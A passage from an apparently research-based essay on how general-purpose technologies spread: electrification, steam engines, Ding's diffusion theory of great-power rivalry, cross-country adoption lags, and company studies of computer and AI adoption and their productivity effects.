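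The other cause they identified was a change in the labour market. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States. The war blocked most of this immigration, and new laws then kept it low. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher than ten years before. Employers became choosier about hiring, and fewer workers left. David and Wright argue that the two causes reinforced each other. For example, a fast, tightly connected production line is easy to disrupt, which makes reliable long-term employees more valuable.

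Management may also have been a cause. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* cites the historian Alfred Chandler's observation that large companies run by salaried managers matured at about the same time. The Ford Motor Company took control of its mines, glassworks and shipping, and in five years it cut the time needed to turn ore in the ground into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Motors may have helped inside the factory, but much of the improvement came from coordinating the steps before materials reached it.

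A comparison with Britain shows that electric motors alone were not enough to match American productivity growth. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. They caught up quickly because the Americans had already made the early mistakes. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% from 1924 to 1937, but this was far below the American rate of the 1920s, and the American lead in output per worker grew during that decade.

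David and Wright suggest that schooling explains part of the difference. American employers could hire from a growing number of high school graduates. These graduates could read, calculate and follow instructions, and completing high school suggested that they were reliable, though they had not learned to operate electric machinery there. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and little replaced them. But Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, and either could have held back its factories regardless of schooling.

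Case histories like these are good evidence about the order of events and the mechanism behind them. Motors came first, then new layouts and redesigned tools, and then productivity rose. Engineers also explained in their reports how a motor on each machine could raise output.

We cannot tell from these histories how much each resource contributed, because cheap power, new buildings, better-schooled workers and professional managers arrived at about the same time and often in the same factories. There may not even be a single answer, because the contribution of cheap power in the 1920s depends on whether one imagines adding it to the new factories or to the old ones, just as the machine in the workshop example was worth more with trained staff.

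### Ding's comparison of nations

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses case histories to argue that countries rise to lead the world economy by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout their own economies. The usual explanation, leading-sector theory, holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in new, fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits from them. Ding (2021) proposed his alternative in an Oxford thesis and developed it in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

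In Ding's view, skill infrastructure decides the outcome. This is his term for the schools, professional bodies and links between universities and industry that widen the pool of people able to apply a technology. A country can have the best inventors and still fall behind if its ordinary firms can't find engineers.

Ding's first case is Britain in the first industrial revolution. He focuses on how widely British industry adopted machinery, whereas a leading-sector account would focus on Britain's dominance in new industries such as cotton textiles. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of the book with Ding's replies, describes the institutions he credits. Trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes gave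 lectures at night.

In the second industrial revolution, Germany had outstanding chemists and strong scientific education, and it led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leader in productivity. Ding argues that this happened because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through American manufacturing, and because many American industries also adopted basic chemical processes.

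Electric motors came too late to explain this American rise. Drezner dates the productivity burst that Ding describes to the late nineteenth century, when motors still drove under 5% of factory machinery. The electric surge of the 1920s widened a lead that the United States already had. The two histories are compatible, but Devine's evidence about motors doesn't support Ding's claim about machine tools.

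The last historical case is the contest between the United States and Japan over computing. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power through its dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors, but it did not. Ding argues that computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, and especially that they did too little to transform Japan's service industries. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review from the Foundation for American Innovation, attributes the difference in Ding's account to America's broad base of software engineers and computer scientists.

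### Japan as a test

Japan is the most useful of the three cases because the two theories predict different outcomes there. If dominating the new industries were enough, Japan would have overtaken the United States. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, see Japan's failure to do so as strong support for Ding's theory over leading-sector theory.

Japan's case is stronger evidence against leading-sector theory than for Ding's alternative. Any theory in which Japan lacked something important would also predict that it would fall short. Another reviewer, David Kang, thinks it lacked people. He gives Japan about a third of the American population in the 1990s, so it would have needed about three times the American output per person to match the American economy. Ding corrects the ratio to about half, but Japan would still have needed about twice the American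 output per person.

Ding replies that he is explaining differences in productivity among large economies, which a smaller population doesn't account for. He adds that Japan was a real challenger. At its peak in the early 1990s, its output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. These figures must measure output differently, because Japan had about half as many people, so 85% of American output per person would give it only about 43% of American total output. The 71% probably uses market exchange rates from when the yen was very strong. Japan had nearly caught up in output per person, the measure closer to productivity, which helps Ding's case. But it never came close to producing the same volume of goods and services as the United States.

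Kang also points to politics, blaming an unwillingness to carry out reforms for Japan's economic growth of only 0.97% a year from 1990 to 2019. At 3% a year, the economy would have ended up almost twice as large as it did. Ding could answer that a country that made poor use of computers would be expected to grow slowly. But slow growth could also have caused the poor use of computers, because firms with flat sales have less reason to buy them and reorganise around them.

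Comparing industries within Japan would help separate these explanations. If Ding is right, Japanese industries with many software engineers should have kept up with their American counterparts while the others fell behind. If politics or demographics held back the whole economy, industries with more engineers should have done little better than the rest.

### What the critics say, and how Ding replies

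Ding studied only three industrial revolutions and knew who had won. This makes it easy to find a skill system that looks right for the winner. Wei and Solingen complain that the book identifies effective institutions from their results instead of specifying them in advance. Germany, for example, had an admired system of scientific education, and someone writing in 1890 could reasonably have expected it to spread new technology better than the American system.

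In his reply in Drezner and colleagues, Ding concedes that he doesn't specify which arrangements work. He says that they took different forms, from evening lectures in Britain to computer science degrees in the United States, but all served to broaden the engineering knowledge that the technology required. This describes the past reasonably well but gives a government little help in choosing between two training programmes. It also makes the theory hard to refute, unless researchers measure how broad a country's skills are before they know how its economy performed.

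The book goes beyond the three revolutions with a statistical comparison of software engineering skills and computer use in a larger group of countries. This addresses the small number of cases for computing, but not for steam or machine tools. Ding also compares his account of each case with rival theories, such as the idea that military threats drive countries to modernise.

Daniel Drezner objects that people can recognise general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. Ding replies that researchers have begun to identify them earlier, for example by counting how many different classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner also finds Ding's book "devoid of politics", since it says little about who gains or loses when a technology spreads. Ding agrees that this needs more work and suggests one political obstacle to training engineers for every industry. Such training benefits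 many groups a little, while subsidies for a single industry benefit a few companies a great deal, so the subsidies may have more determined supporters.

Ding limits his claim in two ways. In an interview with the European Centre for International Political Economy, ECIPE (2025), he says that he wrote the book to explain how technology, if it was the driving force, produced economic leadership, and not to explain everything about why Britain became a great power. Ding (2023) also told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his argument has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A country could be slow to spread AI through its hospitals and shops and still use it effectively in its armed forces.

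### The United States and China

In his book, Ding concludes that the United States is "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI" than China. China's research spending, scientific publications and patents were all rising, and leading-sector theorists treat these as signs of future dominance. Ding gives more weight to China's weaknesses in software engineering and in ordinary businesses' use of digital technology. In EIG's December 2024 interview, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, he described China as a "fast follower" in AI and called the belief that it was about to overtake the United States an illusion.

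In his October 2025 replies in Drezner and colleagues, he calls the United States "well positioned to win" the race to spread AI. He criticises American policymakers for focusing on keeping advanced technology from leaking to China. He thinks turning away Chinese students would be self-destructive, because they add to the number of AI engineers in the United States.

Ding most recently described the contest as a "diffusion marathon", in which AI gradually becomes part of the economy over decades, in an interview published by the *South China Morning Post* in early 2026 and reposted in climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026). Neither a new model nor a year of adoption figures would therefore settle who is winning, and if Ding's forecast is wrong, it could take a long time to show that.

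Others see China as more committed to using AI than Ding's account might suggest. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want a practical tool, not artificial general intelligence, which is similar to Gul's description of their aims. If so, they are pursuing the widespread use that Ding considers decisive. But the government's aims do not show what Chinese firms have achieved. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (October 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa discussed why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many people assume. Chorzempa distinguishes the race for the most capable models from the races to spread AI at home and abroad.

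Kang also takes China's chances seriously because, with four times the American population, it could match the total output of the United States with a quarter of the output per person. He cites a figure from Ding's book that productivity gains accounted for 78% of China's growth from 1978 to 2007. A country that grew mainly by becoming more efficient has presumably been good at absorbing technology. Ding answers that a large population also uses up resources, and that China's total output, at about 65% of the American level, is further behind than Japan's was at its peak, with an even wider gap in productivity.

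Ding's theory is about using a technology, so it leaves open whether American companies will keep making the best models. His cases show that Germany and Japan could lead in important new industries without becoming the most productive economies. They don't show that those industries lost their lead, or that being ahead helped them stay ahead.

AI may also change the role of skills in the theory. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that it could drive its own spread. A motor could not redesign the factory around it, so every country needed engineers to do that. If AI systems can do much of the work of fitting AI into a business, a country with few software engineers could spread AI quickly, provided it had access to good models and enough chips to run them.

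## Regional and national statistics: whether early adopters stayed ahead

In 1800, the English counties of Dorset and Sussex had no steam engines. Researchers can compare such counties with those that had many to estimate what a place needed to use steam, and whether early users were still ahead a century or more later.

### What a county needed to use steam

Thomas Newcomen's steam engines, the first to sell widely, pumped water out of mines. They burned a great deal of coal because every stroke cooled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to reheat. James Watt's later design used much less coal because it condensed the steam in a separate vessel. *The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) uses a list of 2,279 engines to test which features of a county predicted how many engines of each type it gained between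 1775 and 1800.

Expensive coal reduced the number of steam engines a county gained by about six Newcomen engines and four Watt engines, compared with a similar county where coal was cheap. In the 41 counties with recorded prices, each extra shilling per ton was associated with 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines. It made no clear difference to the number of Watt engines, as one would expect if they needed less coal.

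In the estimates that cover all 84 counties, those with more water-wheels gained more Newcomen engines. A Newcomen engine moved too unevenly to drive most machinery, so owners often used it to pump water over a wheel, which made the two technologies complements. Water-wheels had no clear connection with Watt engines, which could turn machinery directly.

In the best-fitting estimates, each additional blast furnace was associated with about 0.35 more Watt engines. Cotton mills made no clear difference, and counties with more wool mills had fewer Newcomen engines in most of the estimates. Nuvolari and colleagues think the wool result comes from averaging two very different regions. Wool manufacturers in the West Riding of Yorkshire adopted steam quickly, while those in the West of England were slow to do so.

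People who could build engines were scarce. Local millwrights put up most Newcomen engines, and until the early 1780s only four ironworks in Britain could cast the iron cylinders. One of them, Carron, opened in Stirling in 1760, and several Scottish counties adopted steam soon afterwards. As a rough measure of engineering skill, Nuvolari and colleagues counted the steam patents that each county's residents had taken out. Each additional patent was associated with about 0.4 more Newcomen engines in the county. Some of these inventors may have learned their trade from engines already nearby, so adoption could partly explain the skill.

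Patents had no consistent connection with Watt engines. A single firm, Boulton and Watt, sold these engines throughout Britain and gave customers printed instructions for assembling and operating them. On average, a county took 68 years to go from 10% to 90% of its estimated final number of Newcomen engines, but only 18 years for Watt engines. Better fuel economy probably explains part of the difference, but a supplier that provides expertise also reduces the need for local expertise.

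### Coal-bearing rock as a test of cause

English counties with many steam engines also had more skilled workers. This doesn't show that engines created skilled jobs, because skilled mechanics could have attracted the engines, or a rich county could have paid for both. Economists try to address this with an instrument, which is something that affects how many engines a county gets but has no other effect on its workers' skills. Coal-bearing rock is a candidate because engines were cheaper to run near coal, and the rock formed more than 300 million years ago, so its location couldn't have depended on where skilled mechanics lived.

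For example, suppose that counties on coal-bearing rock have 4 more engines per 10,000 people than other counties, and that their share of unskilled workers is 12 percentage points lower. If the rock affects skills only through engines, each additional engine per 10,000 people lowers the unskilled share by 3 percentage points. This estimate holds even if some counties had better mechanics to begin with, as long as those counties were no more likely to be on the rock.

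Now suppose coal mines would have lowered the unskilled share by 4 points even without the steam engine. The engines then account for only 8 of the 12 points, and the true effect is 2 points per engine. The calculation would still give 3 points per engine, because the rock leads to both more mines and more engines.

De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf, in *Human Capital Formation During the First Industrial Revolution*, applied this method to the 2,207 engines installed in England by 1800. They took the occupations of more than 2.6 million men from church baptism registers of 1813 to 1820 and sorted them into four skill levels. Going from no engines to the West Riding's density of 0.44 engines per 1,000 people cut a county's share of unskilled men by 13 percentage points, compared with an average share of 42%. They found that the rock was unrelated to how developed or educated counties had been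 before industrialisation. This makes the instrument more credible, though it doesn't rule out that mining affected skills separately from the engines.

De Pleijt and colleagues also calculate that each extra engine meant about 295 fewer unskilled workers, but this looks too high. A 13-point fall in the unskilled share for 0.44 engines per 1,000 people comes to 295 workers per engine only if everyone in the county is counted as a worker, but the occupational data cover only men.

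De Pleijt and colleagues suggest that many factory workers came from farms instead of workshops, so even a modest factory job was a step up in skill. This differs from an older view that early factories replaced skilled craftsmen with unskilled workers. Counties with more steam engines also had larger shares of engineers, wrights and machine makers.

The same increase in engines, however, cut the number of primary schools per person by 64% and widened the gap between male and female literacy by 11 percentage points. It lowered female literacy but had no clear effect on male literacy or school enrolment. Lancashire had 265 engines, while neighbouring Westmorland had none but five times as many schools per person. Steam therefore increased men's work skills but not basic schooling, and a study that measured skills only by literacy would have missed the gain.

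### A wage gap that lasted more than a century

Becker, Dustmann and Ku (2026), in *The Virtuous Cycle Between Skills and Technology*, followed the effects of steam for much longer. They took the number of steam engines in each Prussian county from an 1875 business census, when the average was 6.5 per 1,000 workers. For the parts of Prussia that later belonged to West Germany, they linked these counts to the social security records of people who worked in the same places between 1975 and 2019.

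Wages were 2.6 to 3.5% higher in counties with one standard deviation more engines per worker. The estimate hardly changed when Becker and colleagues controlled for each county's population, literacy, access to rivers and many other conditions around 1871. It was about 1.8 times as large when they used distance from coal-bearing rock as an instrument for engines per worker.

They explain the gap by a cycle in which skills and technology reinforced each other. Steam-powered factories needed people to run, maintain and repair the machines, which encouraged the growth of engineering and technical schools. Once a region had more skilled workers, its firms had more to gain from developing technologies for those workers to use. These technologies raised the demand for skills again, and the wider range of skills also helped people invent.

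Counties with more engines in 1875 had a wider range of occupations in 1939. They also produced 29% more patents between 1980 and 2014, and have about 11% more highly educated workers today.

Becker and colleagues call the cycle "self-reinforcing", which suggests that the lead compounds. But a wage gap measured a century later doesn't show whether the lead grew or shrank. If counties with many engines pay 3% more now, for example, that gap could have grown from 1% in 1900 or shrunk from 10%.

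The modern wage records cover 45 years, long enough to check directly whether the gap compounded. A 3% gap in 1975 that compounded at 1% a year would have reached about 4.6% by 2019. Becker and colleagues instead describe a persistent gap in all three parts of the period. The extra pay workers get from being at a better-paying firm was also fairly steady, at 1.2 to 1.7%.

Early adopters' lead in education grew in percentage points but shrank relative to the average. Among people born in the 1940s, 11.3% were highly skilled workers, and one standard deviation more engines was associated with a share 1.5 percentage points higher. Among people born in 1970 or later, 31.4% were highly skilled, and the associated difference was 2.4 points. Relative to the average, the difference fell from 13% to 8%.

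The lead in patents did not grow steadily either. Among counties with any valuable patents, those with more engines had a clear lead before 1900, no clear lead from 1900 to 1918, and a lead again in the modern figures. The older figures count only patents that stayed in force for at least ten years, so the size of the early lead is hard to compare with that of the modern one.

These results are good evidence that early adopters stayed ahead, but weak evidence that their advantage compounded. A lead can last without a self-reinforcing cycle. For example, a town that grew around its steam engines in 1875 may still have the railway junction, technical college and large employers that came with them.

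### Industrial regions that fell behind

An early start in industry also became a handicap in West Germany. Berbée, Braun and Franke (2024), in *Reversing fortunes of German regions, 1926–2019*, ranked 163 West German labour markets by income per person and compared their ranks with the share of people working in industry in 1882, using the cost of reaching coalfields as an instrument for that share. One standard deviation more industry in 1882 raised a region's rank by 12 percentiles in 1926 and 16 in 1957, but lowered it by 18 in 2019.

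By 1957, these regions' advantage had lasted 75 years and, if anything, was growing. An economist studying them then could easily have concluded that the lead compounded.

Berbée and colleagues think the early industrial regions depended too much on large firms in coal, steel and shipbuilding. When those industries declined after the Second World War, the regions had few other businesses to replace them. The regions also have less innovation and vocational training today. Berbée and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation suggestive. In ZEW's *Early Industrialisation Hampered Economic Development in the Long Term*, Berbée warns against regions becoming "too dependent on individual sectors".

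Becker and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile this with their own result. First, they count engines instead of industrial jobs. Counties that relied on mining in 1882 also have lower wages today in their data, so a county could have gained from its engines while losing from its mines. Second, they study only former Prussian territory, whereas much of the reversal comes from Bavaria, which was mostly agricultural before the war and later became the richest German state.

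The first explanation is hard to test because both studies use coal-based instruments to establish cause. Coal brought steam engines, mines and steelworks to the same places, so neither instrument can fully separate the effect of engines from that of heavy industry. The second explanation is plausible, but leaving out Bavaria excludes the clearest case of a latecomer overtaking the leaders. Within northern Germany, counties with many engines seem to have stayed somewhat ahead of their neighbours, but the south overtook the north. Berbée and colleagues attribute more than half of today's gap between the two regions to differences in early industrialisation.

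### When old equipment still works

Existing investments can also hold back individual firms, as old steam plants did during electrification. In *Gaining Steam*, Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in the earlier switch from water power to steam. They assembled 80,000 records of American flour and lumber mills from the 1850 to 1880 censuses and traced individual mills from one census to the next.

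New mills were four times as likely to use steam as existing mills that had run on water. Over the period, the share of new mills using steam rose from 29% to about 47%, while the share of existing water mills that switched rose from 8% to about 12%. The two kinds of mill used the same inputs and sold the same products. The main obstacle to switching was that the owner had to abandon a working dam or millpond that no one else would buy. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that switching cost about two months' revenue, roughly 90% of it from this lost investment.

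The problem persisted even though most of the old mills closed. Only 2% of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850, but small new mills kept choosing water power because even a small steam engine was expensive to install and maintain. If one of these mills later grew large enough to benefit from steam, it already had a dam. Hornbeck and colleagues call this recurring lock-in. In their simulations, a new technology with low fixed costs spreads quickly even if switching is just as expensive, because small newcomers choose it from the start.

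Places with less potential for water power gained from having fewer water mills to abandon. Counties with one standard deviation less potential had less milling in 1850, but their milling revenue grew by about 21% more than that of other counties over the next decade. New mills produced this growth, while existing mills there closed at a higher rate than elsewhere.

These latecomers were catching up with leaders in water power, so they did not overtake any early leaders in steam. Among steam users, an early start seems to have helped. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that steam made a mill more productive if more mills nearby also used it, probably because the area had more people who knew how to install and repair engines. An early lead could therefore grow as long as the technology stayed the same, but become a disadvantage when a better one arrived.

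### Late arrival and light use

A country can trail in a technology because it started late or because it uses little of what it has. The two are easy to confuse in any single year. In this made-up example, the figures are the number of computers for every $1 million of national output:

| Years after invention | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 20 | 32 | 40 | 44 | 46 |
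| Starts 20 years later | 0 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| Starts with the leader but uses half as much | 10 | 16 | 20 | 22 | 23 |

In year 30, both followers have 20 computers, half as many as the leader. The late starter is still adding computers quickly and has nearly caught up by year 50. The light user has almost stopped adding them and stays at half the leader's level. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical scale, the late starter's curve is the leader's curve moved to the right, and the light user's is the leader's moved down.

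In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) used these two shifts to estimate adoption lags and intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They allowed for the size of each economy, so that a country wouldn't count as a light user just for being poor. The method assumes that a technology's curve has the same shape in every country. When they let the shape vary, they could not reject a common shape in 94% of cases. They discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, mostly because the records didn't cover the early part of the curve, where it bends.

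In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013) illustrate the main result with ships and computers. Indonesia adopted steam and motor ships 131 years after Britain, while Vietnam adopted personal computers only 11 years after the United States. But the gap in intensity of use was wider for computers. Relative to the size of their economies, Britain used about two and a half times as much shipping as Indonesia, and the United States used about five times as many computers as Vietnam.

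The same pattern appears across the whole sample, where the average adoption lag fell from 130 years for spinning machinery to 6 years for the internet, and fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones. But the intensity of use in non-Western countries, relative to Western ones, fell by about 0.5% for each year later that a technology was invented.

This second trend was uneven. The average country's intensity was 27% of the Western level for cars, but 55% for personal computers and 47% for the internet. Comin and Mestieri found that a steady decline fitted the data somewhat better than a single drop around 1860. Still, someone who extended their trend line to the next technology could easily overestimate the gap.

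They then put their estimates into a growth model to see how much of the divergence in incomes late arrival and light use could explain. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. By their calculation the ratio grew 3.9-fold, and in the model it grew 2.95-fold, or about 75% as much. The 2013 version gave 80%, which fell to 67% if demand for technology could rise faster or slower than income.

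Adoption lags account for about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the model, the income ratio grew by 32% up to 1900, but would have grown by only 16% if intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level. Lags shrank in the twentieth century, which by itself would have brought incomes closer together. If relative intensity had stayed constant, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820, so the twentieth-century divergence in the model comes from changes in relative intensity.

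These shares depend on the model, which assumes that using a technology more intensively raises productivity by a certain amount. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why intensity diverged, but they mention taxes, a lack of roads for cars and trucks, and limited access to credit as possible reasons. Roads and credit are complementary resources, so the result fits the idea that a lack of such resources limits use long after a technology has arrived. A country could get a new AI model on its release day and still make little use of it for decades.

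### Many users, few producers

With data on hundreds of counties, economists can detect an effect on wages as small as 3%, which they could not do from the history of a single town. Identifying the resource that produced the effect is much harder. Becker and colleagues attribute about 47% of the wage gap to more productive firms and 19% to education, and leave a third unexplained. But they measure a firm's productivity by how much more it pays than other firms would pay the same worker, so the largest part of their explanation for high wages is that the firms pay well. Good firms also attract educated workers, who in turn improve the firms, so any division of the wage gap between firms and education is partly arbitrary.

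The list of British engines also includes those of one leading producer, Boulton and Watt. Watt engines made up about 44% of those built between 1775 and 1800, and almost all of them came from this firm. It had a more efficient engine, a partner who was good at marketing, and a patent on the separate condenser. The patent expired in 1800, the year the list ends, so the list can't show whether the firm kept its lead without that protection.

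Even a longer list would cover only one such firm. To study AI developers as de Pleijt and colleagues studied counties, an economist would need dozens of developers, some of which had more chips for accidental reasons, comparable to the rock beneath Lancashire. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and those with the most chips also tend to have the most money and researchers.

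## Company studies: computers, then AI

Thousands of companies bought computers in the 1980s and 1990s and organised their work in different ways, so economists could look among them for the pattern from the workshop example.

### Computers, skills and teamwork

*Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) used data on several hundred large American firms to test whether computers, a reorganised workplace, and new products and services complement one another. Six survey questions measured how each firm organised its work: three on teamwork, two on whether employees chose their own pace and methods, and one on employee involvement.

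Bresnahan and colleagues used two tests of whether computers and teamwork are complements. If they are, firms with a lot of one should tend to acquire the other, and firms with both should produce more than the separate effects of each would predict. Either test can mislead on its own. Managers may buy computers and set up teams because both are in fashion, and a well-run firm may do both and be productive for other reasons. Both tests showed signs of complementarity. Fashion alone would not explain both results, but unusually good managers could.

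Firms that made these changes also tended to employ more skilled workers. The reorganisation may be part of the reason, because employees who choose how to do their jobs make more decisions than those who follow instructions.

### The same computers under different owners

Output per hour in the United States grew by 1.3% a year from 1980 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2006. In Europe, growth slowed from 2.3% to 1.4% over the same periods, although computers cost about the same there. Either conditions in America helped, such as its large market or lighter regulation, or American companies used their computers better. In *Americans Do IT Better*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) separated the two explanations by studying American companies' sites in Britain, which faced the British market and regulations.

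The data covered more than 11,000 British sites between 1995 and 2003. Doubling a site's stock of computer equipment went with 6.3% higher productivity under American multinationals and 4.6% under other foreign multinationals. (Both figures use a common approximation, and an exact doubling gives about 4.5% and 3.3%.) British-owned sites did about as well as those owned by non-American multinationals. The American advantage was clear only in industries that used computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale, where American owners got about twice the return.

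Bloom and colleagues followed British sites that changed hands to check whether American companies had simply bought sites that already used computers well. Before the takeovers, the sites that Americans later bought got no more from their computers than the sites that others bought. They began to get more only in the second year after the takeover, which suggests that the new owners needed time to change how people worked. The samples are small, with 261 observations from before the takeovers and 1,006 from after, and the change in the American advantage is only borderline statistically significant.

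A second dataset, on 720 firms in seven European countries, offers some evidence of what the new owners might have changed. Interviewers asked managers how they hired, rewarded, promoted and removed staff, and scored the answers without the managers' knowledge. American-owned firms scored higher on average, and firms with higher scores got more from their computers. After Bloom and colleagues accounted for this, the American advantage in using computers fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Scores for other kinds of management, such as setting targets or running the shop floor, made no clear difference.

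The takeovers are good evidence that a firm's organisation matters, because the site and the country stayed the same while the owner changed. The evidence that staff management in particular matters is weaker. The interviews took place in 2006, but the company accounts went back to 1999, and firms with demanding promotion policies may differ from others in ways the interviews did not cover.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that these differences could account for about half of the gap in productivity growth between the United States and the European Union in the decade after 1995. They suggest that the advantage depended on computers getting cheaper quickly, and that the American surge may have ended when prices began falling more slowly around 2005. On that reading, better management gave American firms a faster start on each new wave of computers, but their lead did not keep growing by itself.

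### How many firms use AI, and how much

About 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note based on Census Bureau data. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, according to Gowder's summary of the note. The Census figure for March 2026 was only about 17%. But *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) shows that the trend has been upward since the survey began, and that large firms generally use AI more than small ones.

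Surveys of executives give much higher numbers. Between November 2025 and January 2026, three central banks and an Australian university asked nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries the same questions. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the results, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI.

As with the McKinsey survey, firm size could explain much of the difference. For example, an economy might have 90 firms with 10 employees each and 10 firms with 1,000 each. If 9 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI, then 17% of firms use it, but those firms employ 74% of the workers. A survey that mainly reaches large firms, or gives them more weight, will produce a figure closer to 74%.

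Both figures also count firms that barely use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve review completed mostly in June, concludes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Surveys of workers also suggest light use. Half of workers had used AI at work by late 2025, but in a September 2025 Pew survey, which Baily and colleagues cite, only 21% said they used it for at least some of their work.

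Use is also concentrated in a few industries. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information sector, which includes much of the software industry, mentioned AI or related skills, compared with 7% across all sectors.

In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms, who reported productivity gains from AI and expected larger ones. The measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived. This may be because some benefits, such as better service, don't yet bring in more revenue, but executives may also overrate a tool they have just paid for. Surveys like these are good for tracking how far AI has spread, but much less reliable for measuring what it has achieved.

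### Use across countries

Comin and Mestieri found that countries have differed more in how intensively they used recent technologies than in when they got them. Early figures for AI show a similar gap. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with average use per working-age person scores 1.

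| Country | Use of Claude relative to working-age population |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7 |
| Singapore | 4.57 |
| Australia | 4.10 |
| South Korea | 3.73 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much per working-age person as India did. India still had the second-largest share of total use (7.2%), after the United States (21.6%). Use per person was strongly correlated with income. People in countries with high use per person used Claude for a wider range of work, including education, science and business. More than half of Indian use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide.

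These figures date from August 2025 and cover only one company's product. A country where most people prefer ChatGPT or a local model will look as if it hardly uses AI. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the index can't be used for Ding's comparison between China and the United States.

Appel and colleagues also looked at businesses that connect Claude to their own software. In 77% of this use, the business handed Claude a task instead of working on it together. These businesses seemed to care less about the price of a task than about whether the model could do it well. For complex work, the model needed a lot of background information, which may be scattered across a firm's systems or known only to employees. Gathering it can require new databases and changes in how people record their work, which Appel and colleagues think could hold back some firms. If so, well-organised records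 are a complementary resource for AI that a firm can't get by subscribing to a better model.

### Early losses in American factories

The most detailed evidence on what happens after a firm adopts AI comes from American manufacturing and predates generative AI. It covers systems that inspect products with cameras, predict machine failures, or forecast sales. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. The figure was about 8% when weighted by how much the plants relied on it. Managers most often cited cost as the obstacle, followed by the lack of a suitable use.

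An earlier paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), estimates AI's effect on these plants' performance. Plants with more AI produced more, but they were also larger. Among plants of similar size in the same industry, the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. AI users also had more machinery. After adjusting for that as well, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

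A loss of 1.33% is small, and other differences between the plants could have produced it. McElheran and colleagues therefore followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2017, assuming that almost none used AI in 2012. Firms that adopted more AI saw sales, productivity and profits fall relative to other firms, and performance fell about 2% for each standard deviation of AI use. Because the study compared each firm with its own past, permanent differences between firms, such as a good location, can't explain this result. But firms may have turned to AI because they were already getting into trouble.

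A third method, which uses an instrument as the steam studies did with coal, gives a loss of roughly 44%. The instrument is whether a plant's manager said that a lack of AI expertise was holding them back. McElheran and colleagues assume that this lack of expertise affects a plant's productivity only through its use of AI, after they allow for differences in management, education and other technology.

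The 44% figure needs a lot of caution. Plants whose managers did not report a lack of expertise used only about 8% more AI than plants whose managers did. If this means 0.08 of a standard deviation, as the construction of the index suggests, these plants were about 5% less productive than the others, and the method multiplies that difference, along with any error in it, by about 12 to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation. The instrument could also be partly a result of AI use, because a plant that already uses AI has probably acquired some expertise.

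McElheran and colleagues tested the instrument on plants where AI expertise shouldn't lead to AI use. Workshops that make small custom orders, for example, rarely have enough repetitive data for AI, so even a manager with AI expertise would have little reason to use it. In those plants, the answer about expertise predicted neither more AI use nor clearly lower productivity. This is reassuring, though expertise might still affect productivity directly in other kinds of plant.

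Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to the plants that used a lot of AI but would not have done so without the expertise, which were about 3% of the total. These plants were much less likely than average to be highly digitalised, so they may have been trying to use AI with poor data. A firm that was ready for AI and would have adopted it anyway could have had a much smaller loss, or none.

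### Real disruption and missing management

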